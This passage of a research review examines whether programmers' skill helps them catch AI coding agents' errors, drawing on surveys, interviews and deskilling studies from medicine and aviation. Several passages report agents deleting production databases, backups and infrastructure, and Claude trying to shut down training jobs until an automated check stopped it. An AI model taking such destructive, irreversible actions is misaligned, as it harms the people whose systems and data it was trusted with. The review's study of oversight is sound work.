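Fortune (2026) traces the disaster to the setup mistake on the new laptop. But Grigorev caught the first consequence of that mistake within moments, because the evidence was on his screen and he knew roughly how many resources to expect. His skill failed an hour later, when judging the command required knowing what the agent had done to a file in the meantime. He told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the live record and then run the command, because he knows exactly what that does. Bainbridge's account of automation predicts this kind of failure, in which someone has the general knowledge but has lost track of the current state of the system.

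He was also running the agent with permission checks switched off, and he says he was overconfident in his Terraform skills and probably still is. Confidence based on real ability may have made him more willing to let the agent continue. He writes that he over-relied on the agent, and that he now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by lifeof_jer, describes a similar loss with a different cause. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the hosting company. lifeof_jer blames failures at both vendors. This is weaker evidence about expertise than Grigorev's case, in which a skilled engineer saw the command and let it run. Even a skilled programmer can do little to interrupt a nine-second deletion, so protection has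 to come earlier, from limits on what the agent can reach.

Grigorev's account shows that an expert can approve a disastrous command in his own subject, but not how often experts do this or whether beginners do it more. Counts of public incidents can mislead because they also depend on how many such commands each group receives. Suppose that in one year agents propose 200 disastrous commands to experts, who stop 95% of them, and ten to beginners, who stop half. The public would hear of ten disasters involving experts and five involving beginners, although experts were ten times less likely to let a given command through. Beginners seldom control a live database, and they may be less willing to publish an account of losing one.

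When programmers catch an AI tool's mistake in time, there is usually no public record of it. If Grigorev had checked the folder before the last command ran, he would have had no incident to write about. Anthropic published three near misses from its own offices in an announcement promoting the automated check that stopped them. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes and delete jobs, which would have interrupted training on hundreds of chips. There is no comparable list of commands that engineers read, understood and refused.

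## Surveys and first-person accounts by programmers

Usage records show that someone approved a change, but not whether she understood it or had doubts. Researchers can ask about this in surveys and interviews. Some of these studies also include people who can't program at all, whom most of the experiments left out. But people may overstate how carefully they check.

### Who says they check

The survey by Fawzy and colleagues gives the clearest comparison of people with different levels of programming experience. In February 2026 they questioned three groups of 54 people who vibe-coded: non-developers with no formal training, novices who had taken courses or built small projects, and people with professional or academic experience of writing or reviewing code. Three-quarters of the respondents used ChatGPT, so many probably worked with a chatbot more than with an agent.

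The three groups agreed to about the same extent that AI-written code is often flawed and that it can look correct while having deeper problems. Anyone could pick up these general claims from the news, so similar answers don't show that non-developers understand the risks as well as professionals do.

The groups also gave similar answers to most of the questions about checking. The table shows the median answers to five of these questions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

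| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I run AI-generated code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I test or review it carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I trust it even when I don't fully understand it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| If there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the AI's code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

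Only the last two rows show statistically significant differences. Non-developers agreed more than professionals with both statements, and more than novices with the last one. Novices and professionals did not differ significantly on either statement.

Non-developers' answers also seem to conflict. They typically said they tested or reviewed the code carefully, but also that they sometimes gave up because they couldn't understand it. For many of them, careful testing presumably means trying out the program. A shop owner could download his own invoices from every page of his site and reasonably call that careful, without discovering that customers can read each other's invoices.

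Fawzy and colleagues also asked how often people checked AI-generated code before using it. About 45% of professionals said they always did, while about the same share of novices said they often did. Only non-developers answered "never". The three groups differed significantly overall, but the researchers report no test comparing novices with professionals on this question. With 54 professionals, the 45% figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

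Ten of the survey's 11 significant differences between pairs of groups involved non-developers. In the other, novices agreed more than professionals that AI let them build software they could not have built otherwise. This fits the experiments with programmers, in which skill seemed to help until people could follow the code, and further experience helped much less.

The study could still have missed a real difference between novices and professionals. The researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized differences, and the medians for giving up on debugging (4, 3 and 2) fall in the expected order. Participants also classified themselves, and of the 96 who answered the classification question twice, four weeks apart, 25 changed their answer, mostly to "novice". Such errors make differences between the groups harder to detect.

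### Practice with AI and practice without it

Fawzy and colleagues also examined which parts of experience matter by modelling people's answers using their group, how long they had been vibe coding, and how many hours a week they spent vibe coding and coding without AI. With all of these in the model, being a professional no longer significantly predicted how often people checked, but weekly hours of coding without AI did. Each step up the scale for those hours went with 15% higher odds of checking more often (95% confidence interval 1% to 31%), so the odds were roughly twice as high at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Neither how long people had been vibe coding nor how many hours a week they spent on it had a detectable effect on how often they checked, although those who had been vibe coding for longer were less inclined to prompt again instead of debugging.

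This result is easy to overinterpret. Nearly half of the non-developers never coded without AI, while about half of the professionals did so for at least 11 hours a week, so the model can hardly separate the effect of being a professional from the effect of those hours. It still estimated 40% higher odds of frequent checking for professionals than for non-developers, with an interval from 17% lower to 134% higher. Distrust of AI may also lead people both to write more code by hand and to check more of what the AI writes. None of the factors significantly predicted who gave up on debugging, the checking habit on which the groups differed most.

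If coding by hand leads people to check AI-written code, a professional who hands all her coding to an agent might gradually check less. A one-time survey cannot show whether that happens.

Programming experience and experience with AI tools were also related differently to how much autonomy developers at Microsoft would give AI. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI involved in their work over the next one to three years. Three language models rated the 1,535 answers on a five-level scale of autonomy, and two researchers checked a sample. The median developer would let AI do the work as long as nothing took effect without approval. In 26% of the answers, developers would let AI proceed without requiring approval.

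Experience in software engineering did not significantly predict how much autonomy developers would accept, but experience with AI did. Each additional standard deviation of AI experience raised the odds of accepting more autonomy by about 30%, and risk tolerance had a slightly larger effect. The result for AI experience matches the usage records, in which people with more Claude Code sessions more often approved its actions automatically. People who have used AI a lot may know better what it can do, so this pattern isn't evidence of overreliance.

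The study is also relevant to the idea that experts are more careful because they have more to lose. When developers felt more accountable for a task, they were less willing to let AI produce the work. But accountability had no significant effect on whether they would let AI make decisions without needing approval, and they were more willing to do so on mentally demanding tasks. They also accepted more autonomy in testing, code review and security than in writing code. So developers seem fairly willing to delegate some of the checking, though many wanted a human to have the final say. The developers were stating preferences about the future, and they may behave differently when an agent is waiting for their approval.

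Practice might at least make people's trust more accurate. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 advanced computer science students, about half of whom had never used Copilot. The students rated their trust in Copilot before and after an 80-minute class on it, and again after a 10-day project in which they used it to add a feature to a codebase of about 23,500 lines.

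After the class, 49% of the students said their trust in Copilot had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After the project, the figures were 39% and 37%, so the students were more divided after real work than after a short demonstration. Their average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" barely changed, from 2.96 out of five at the start to 3.15 at the end. Their sense that they knew what Copilot would do next changed most. It rose from 2.59 to 3.58 during the class, which included a ten-minute explanation of how language models work and 13 minutes of practice, and reached 3.83 after the project.

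Shah and colleagues did not test whether the students' predictions had improved, and people can feel that a tool is predictable long before they can say where it will fail. Still, the project seems to have taught the students something about Copilot's limits, since more than a third wrote afterwards that it needs a competent programmer to do some of the work.

### Trusting what one can verify

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), more than 14,000 people answered a question about trust in AI. The largest group, 48%, trusted AI's output when they could easily verify it. Another 16% trusted it only for low-risk work, and 16% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions, while 12% did not trust it for most work.

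Stack Overflow's 2026 survey reports that more than 87% of respondents have some kind of trust in AI tools, compared with 31% the year before. Most of this increase probably comes from the wording. The 2025 survey asked about the accuracy of AI tools, while the 2026 figure combines several kinds of trust and includes people who trust AI only after checking its work. ADTmag (2026) gives a slightly different figure for 2025, reporting that trust had fallen from 40% to 29%. The share with a favourable view of AI tools changed much less between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, from 60% to 62%.

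The figures suggest that most programmers think of their trust as conditional, but they combine respondents at every level of experience, so they don't show whether veterans set stricter conditions than beginners. The uses programmers report are also consistent with conditional trust. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those developing with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, and only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

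Beginners also describe basing their use of AI on whether they can check the result. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, for whom this mattered more than deadlines or the difficulty of the task. One junior engineer said she would never use AI for something she had never done, because she wouldn't know if the answer was right.

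"I trust it when I can verify it" is a sensible rule, but its value depends on how well a programmer judges what she can verify. The programmers Kaufman and Murali tested were as confident in their wrong judgements as in their right ones, so they could have sincerely endorsed the rule.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate work they could quickly check for correctness. But some also gave Claude work in areas they knew little about, if they thought the task was simple. One admitted to not knowing Linux very well and said that using Claude made up for this. Deciding that a task is simple takes some knowledge of the field, so this exception allows people to delegate the work they are least able to check.

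The interviews also support the premise that experts recognise faults that others miss. A security engineer described a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind that a very talented junior engineer might propose. Only somebody with experience would have seen the problem. This is one engineer's account of a fault that was caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many others were missed.

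Confidence in oneself and confidence in the tool may have opposite effects on critical thinking. Lee and colleagues (2025), cited by Wu and colleagues, surveyed knowledge workers and found that those more confident in generative AI reported less critical thinking when using it, while those more confident in their own abilities reported more. This resembles what John Lee found with his pasteurisation plant three decades earlier. If it holds for programmers, skill should make them think harder about an agent's work, but long, good experience with the agent should make them think less. Both effects would then apply to a senior engineer who has used agents every day for two years.

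### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked separately about reviewing code and about approving actions, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords. About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

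A programmer who reads every line of the invoice function might therefore still approve, without close review, a command that deletes the invoices. The habit of inspecting diffs, which show what a change adds and removes, did seem to carry over. Developers who did this approved four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review less often.

In the survey's strangest result, 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier use could explain this, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and for how long people had used agents. The odds were still 2.8 times as high for developers who knew of a problem (confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8).

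Knowing about incidents did not go with closer review, though one would expect it to if awareness were a strong protection. This does not establish that awareness makes people careless, because the adjustment doesn't cover how many requests a developer faces in a day or how dangerous they are. People who tend to tick more boxes would also look both more aware and more lax, although removing the 12 respondents who gave the same answer for every type of action made no difference.

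The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving agents' actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. The survey found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with more safeguards, though some of those working on safety-critical systems may have safeguards that make these approvals less dangerous.

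Developers also seem to have a usual level of trust that they apply across tasks. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between kinds of work accounted for only 2%. Well-calibrated developers would presumably grant more autonomy for documentation than for security, and these developers did on average, but only slightly more. The result doesn't rule out good calibration, because most of the remaining variation could come from individuals adjusting to each task in their own way. Developers may also keep a single setting because many agents apply the same permissions to a whole session.

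Wu and colleagues did not compare developers by programming skill, and the largest group had three to five years of experience. Their results are therefore much better evidence about awareness than about seniority.

### Accounts from people who check less

Several of Anthropic's engineers described how their checking had changed. One compared Claude Code to Google Maps. This engineer first used the app only for unfamiliar routes, then for mostly familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute, trusting that it had considered all the options. This is a first-person account of the feedback loop that Parasuraman and Manzey describe. The engineer's growing trust might still be well calibrated, because a navigation app has data on traffic that the driver can't see.

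More than half of the staff surveyed said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, and in interviews they said they worked closely with Claude and validated what it produced. Some feared losing the skills needed to write and criticise code, which would make them worse at supervising Claude. In the company's usage data, the number of actions Claude Code took between human inputs rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months. The change shows that "active supervision" can describe different amounts of attention, although the models had improved and the engineers may have supervised just as well by checking the finished work.

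Malouf, the engineer who could no longer pass a coding test, describes barely supervising his AI agent. He pastes colleagues' technical questions into it, including some on subjects he doesn't know well, and sends back the answers in his own words. In meetings he types questions into the agent as people ask them. He mostly just improves the wording and often can't judge the substance, so his colleagues receive unchecked AI output that sounds like the opinion of an engineer with more than ten years of experience. He calls this lazy and thinks many engineers work similarly.

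Simon Willison also checks less than he used to, but he could read and understand the code he skips, whereas Malouf can't assess answers on subjects he doesn't understand.

Two engineers' essays about their habits give little evidence of how common those habits are. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the respondents admitted that they sometimes approved agents' code without fully understanding it, to save the time of rewriting it. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to do this. Some respondents (46%) worried about having to answer for code that they only partly understood or that no longer felt like their own, and 69% thought line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce.

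### How self-report may flatter experts

Professional programmers know that they are supposed to review code, so those who run it unread may be less willing than non-developers to admit it, even in an anonymous survey. A little exaggeration would greatly distort the results. If 30% of professionals always checked AI-generated code, and one in five of the others falsely claimed to, 44% would report always checking, which is almost exactly what Fawzy and colleagues found.

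Honest answers can mislead too. Programmers who say they "always check" might read every line or only glance at the file, and none of the surveys measured which. People also can't report the faults they missed, and their memories are unreliable. Some pilots remembered warning signs that had never appeared, and the developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 36% reported no type of action that they often approved without close review, but when Anthropic's vendor slipped a dangerous command into testers' sessions, only 13.6% refused it. These were different people in different situations, so the comparison only suggests that people review less carefully than they report.

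The 45% figure is therefore weak evidence that professionals check reliably, as are the reports of close supervision that Anthropic's staff gave their employer. Other findings are more credible because exaggeration would have pushed them in the opposite direction. If professionals overstate their checking more than novices do, the true gap between the two groups is even smaller than the survey suggests. Exaggeration can't explain why the survey found no difference, though a small sample and muddled classification may have hidden a real one.

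Admissions deserve more weight than boasts because few people would falsely claim to approve code they don't understand. The true share of programmers who do so may well be above half. The main risk is that careless respondents agree with everything, but Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of their submissions to remove careless, duplicate and fake answers.

Both self-reports and an experiment support the finding that non-developers more often give up on code they can't understand. Dissanayake and colleagues counted the faults people fixed and found that beginners fixed far fewer silent defects than advanced programmers did. No experiment of that kind has shown that professionals check as often as they say they do.

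## Whether skill survives long use of automation

Programming skill can help people catch an agent's mistakes only as long as they keep that skill. Bainbridge expected operators to get worse at a job once they stopped doing it by hand, and some of Anthropic's engineers fear the same will happen to them. If they are right, a senior engineer's advantage over beginners at catching faults might be large in her first year of using agents and almost gone by her tenth.

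Suppose a programmer reads the invoice function without help and overlooks the missing ownership check. She may once have known how to check permissions and have forgotten, which is *deskilling*. She may never have learned how this system handles permissions, because an agent has always dealt with them. Or she may be able to see the fault but have got into the habit of skimming. She needs practice if she has forgotten and teaching if she never learned, but if she is skimming, she may need only a reason to pay attention. Most studies measure how well people perform without the tool, which doesn't by itself show which of these causes is responsible.

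### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill to AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were in a trial, the equipment turned the AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these with examinations from the three months before the AI arrived.

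The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the estimate.

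But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which could have shown whether the doctors were hurrying. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having the examination, so the extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons other than age and sex.

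The examinations done with AI add to the doubt. In the same three months, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, also below the 28.4% they found before they had it. That gap could be due to chance, but AI increased detection by about eight points on average in randomised trials, so one would expect a rise. Busier doctors or healthier patients could explain the result, since either would lower detection both with and without AI. The Polish data also fit an explanation suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, that doctors in the earlier trials had also become worse at working without AI, which made the AI look more useful than it was.

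All four centres found fewer adenomas when working without AI than they had before they started using it. The rate fell most, by about 12 percentage points, at the centre where it had been highest. Part of that high rate may have been luck, which would help explain the larger drop. Luck doesn't explain why the average fell, unless the researchers had chosen centres that were doing unusually well.

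Osmani also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A change in habits seems more likely to me than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. If doctors kept doing this on days without AI, they would miss more adenomas even though they still knew what one looks like. The doctors in Budzyń and colleagues' own study found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a considerable drop.

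In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some such change may be reasonable, because a doctor who gives less attention to finding polyps can give more to exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

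### Later studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

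| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unassisted rate changed significantly. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no detectable difference to the experienced ones, much as in the experiments where weaker clinicians gained most from good advice. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill.

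Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it by the final measurements. A decline that ends when doctors stop using AI would look more like a habit than a lost skill. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than five millimetres, so if the Polish doctors were mostly missing polyps that small, the same decline could have happened in Norway without being detected.

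A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years, with AI installed in half of the examination rooms. Like the doctors in Poland, they worked both with and without AI throughout, but their unassisted detection did not decline. Those who had found many adenomas before the AI was installed seemed to improve. So alternating between working with and without AI doesn't always make people worse at working without it.

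This study was not randomised either, and some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that examinations without AI found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those with it. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answers that the cancers averaged two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference. They conclude that there were probably unmeasured differences between the patients in the two groups. That is plausible, but such differences could also have hidden a decline in skill.

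On this evidence, I would not assume that a few months with AI makes experienced doctors forget how to find adenomas. The Polish result is a reason to test for the effect elsewhere, but the studies that have done so have not found it.

A loss of unaided skill might also matter less if the AI were always available. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that, in a randomised study of American veterans' hospitals, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received the AI and fell slightly at the others. Patients at the hospitals with the AI were better off, whatever happened to their doctors' unaided skill. But a programmer still needs her own skill when she uses an agent, because she has to judge what it produces.

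### Accountants and airline pilots

People may take longer than three months, or even three years, to forget a job they know well. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied an IT services firm that stopped using a program that managed accounts for its fixed assets, such as equipment. The accountants had relied on the program for more than a decade, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a news article for *Nature*. Without it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

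This is a case study of one firm, so it shows that such forgetting can happen but not how common it is. Perhaps more usefully, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues observe that the loss can stay hidden while the software is running. Nobody at the firm had a reason to test whether the accountants could still do the work. Programmers who always have an agent available may be in the same position. Malouf learned only from a coding test that he could no longer write a basic program.

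Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, argues that people have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation. He thinks problems arise when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough to take over. A programmer who forgets how to lay out a web page by hand has probably lost little. But if she forgets how access rules work and still approves changes to the invoice function, her approval gives much less assurance than people would expect from her job title.

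Airline pilots provide better measurements of what people can still do without automation. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) tested 30 pilots from US airlines in a simulator. They flew five basic manoeuvres using only raw instrument readings, with no briefing. An examiner graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 met the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate. Average grades ranged from below 2.4 for flying a holding pattern to 3.2 for taking off.

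In a questionnaire, all 30 pilots had agreed at least somewhat that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an instrument landing approach and a missed approach in this way. Gillen concludes that they had a false sense of confidence. But about four in five also agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined over time, so most of them evidently knew about the decline but underestimated it. A programmer who admits to being rusty may likewise overestimate how well she can still judge an agent's code.

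Gillen had no earlier grades for these pilots, so the results don't show how much each pilot's skills had declined. He also found that pilots of smaller airliners took off and landed far more often than pilots of larger ones but did no better. Most of the pilots said they usually flew by hand at low altitude, but they may have done so with computer guidance on their displays. If so, practising with that guidance did little to maintain their ability to fly without it. But with only 30 pilots, Gillen could have missed a benefit from the extra takeoffs and landings.

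Some skills survive long use of automation better than others. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with progressively less automation. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that extensive use of automation had weakened some of the pilots' mental skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Inside Science quotes Casner calling building and updating a picture of the flight "flat-out intellectual work." The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft had held up reasonably well.

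Programming involves much more of this kind of work than anything like steering. If the same pattern holds, a programmer who has used agents for years might still write a familiar loop easily but struggle to work out which other parts of the system depend on it. She would need that second, more fragile ability to catch a missing ownership check. Casner and colleagues also suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills better if they actively follow the flight while the automation is flying. A programmer who follows an agent's reasoning and predicts its next step might therefore keep more of her skill than one who only reads its summary. Applying these findings to programmers is a guess, because the study tested pilots in a simulator.

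### Learning a new library with AI

The most relevant experiment on programmers tested how well they learned something new. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least weekly and had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

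Anthropic, where the research took place, reports average scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without it. The paper gives the raw difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With 52 participants, the true effect could be anywhere from a quarter of the measured one to nearly double. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

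The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. If they are right, programmers who use AI get less practice in the skill they most need to catch its mistakes.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so experience did not remove the disadvantage of using AI, though it may have reduced it. The disadvantage would have had to differ between the most experienced group and those with four to six years of coding by about one and a half times the average effect to stand out from chance. The least experienced group had only four people, so we can learn almost nothing about beginners from it.

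How people used the AI seems to have mattered more. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants who had AI into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
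| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people who used the AI to understand the work averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. Handing the work to the AI saved only a few minutes, and the people who kept asking it to fix their code were the slowest.

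The researchers did not assign people to these groups. Someone who already understands programming well may be more inclined to ask about concepts, and would probably have done better on the quiz anyway. The group without AI must also have included people who would have handed all the work to AI if they could. Anthropic accepts that the grouping doesn't show that any way of using AI causes people to learn more. Researchers could easily test this by telling some people to ask only for explanations and others to ask only for code.

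*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school students learning mathematics. Those who could use GPT-4 did 48% better than the others on practice problems, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Together with the Trio experiment, this trial makes it fairly likely that people learn less when an AI does the work for them. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, because people need to think less about what to ask, but they tested only a chat assistant running GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

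### Forgetting what one already knows

Participants in the Trio experiment did not know how to use Trio beforehand, and they took the quiz minutes after the tasks. The experiment therefore measured learning, not the loss of existing skill. The *Scientific American* version of Lenharo's article nevertheless carries a subheading that AI degrades the abilities of software engineers, although this trial is her only experimental evidence about them.

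Experts can still become less able to check code over time if they stop learning, because programmers regularly have to take up new libraries, languages and systems. A senior engineer who leaves every new one to an agent may remember everything she knew five years ago and still be unable to check most of the code she approves, even as her years of experience increase.

The leading studies don't establish whether senior programmers who use AI forget what they once knew. Lenharo's overview from June 2026 cites no study that tested experienced programmers before and after long use of AI. Malouf's failed coding test is consistent with deskilling, but many programmers who never use AI would also struggle with a textbook exercise they hadn't practised for years.

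A good study would test how well experienced engineers find planted faults without AI before they start using agents, and again a year or two later. It would need a comparison group who kept writing code by hand, because people's skills also change for other reasons. As in the Norwegian trial, researchers could then take the agent away for several weeks and test the engineers again. Those who quickly returned to their old level had probably only stopped paying attention, while those who didn't had probably lost some of the ability.

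Such a study would be hard to run now. METR had trouble finding developers who would do even some of their tasks without AI, and in this study one group would have to avoid it for a year or more. Those who agreed would probably enjoy writing code by hand and might have kept their skills anyway.
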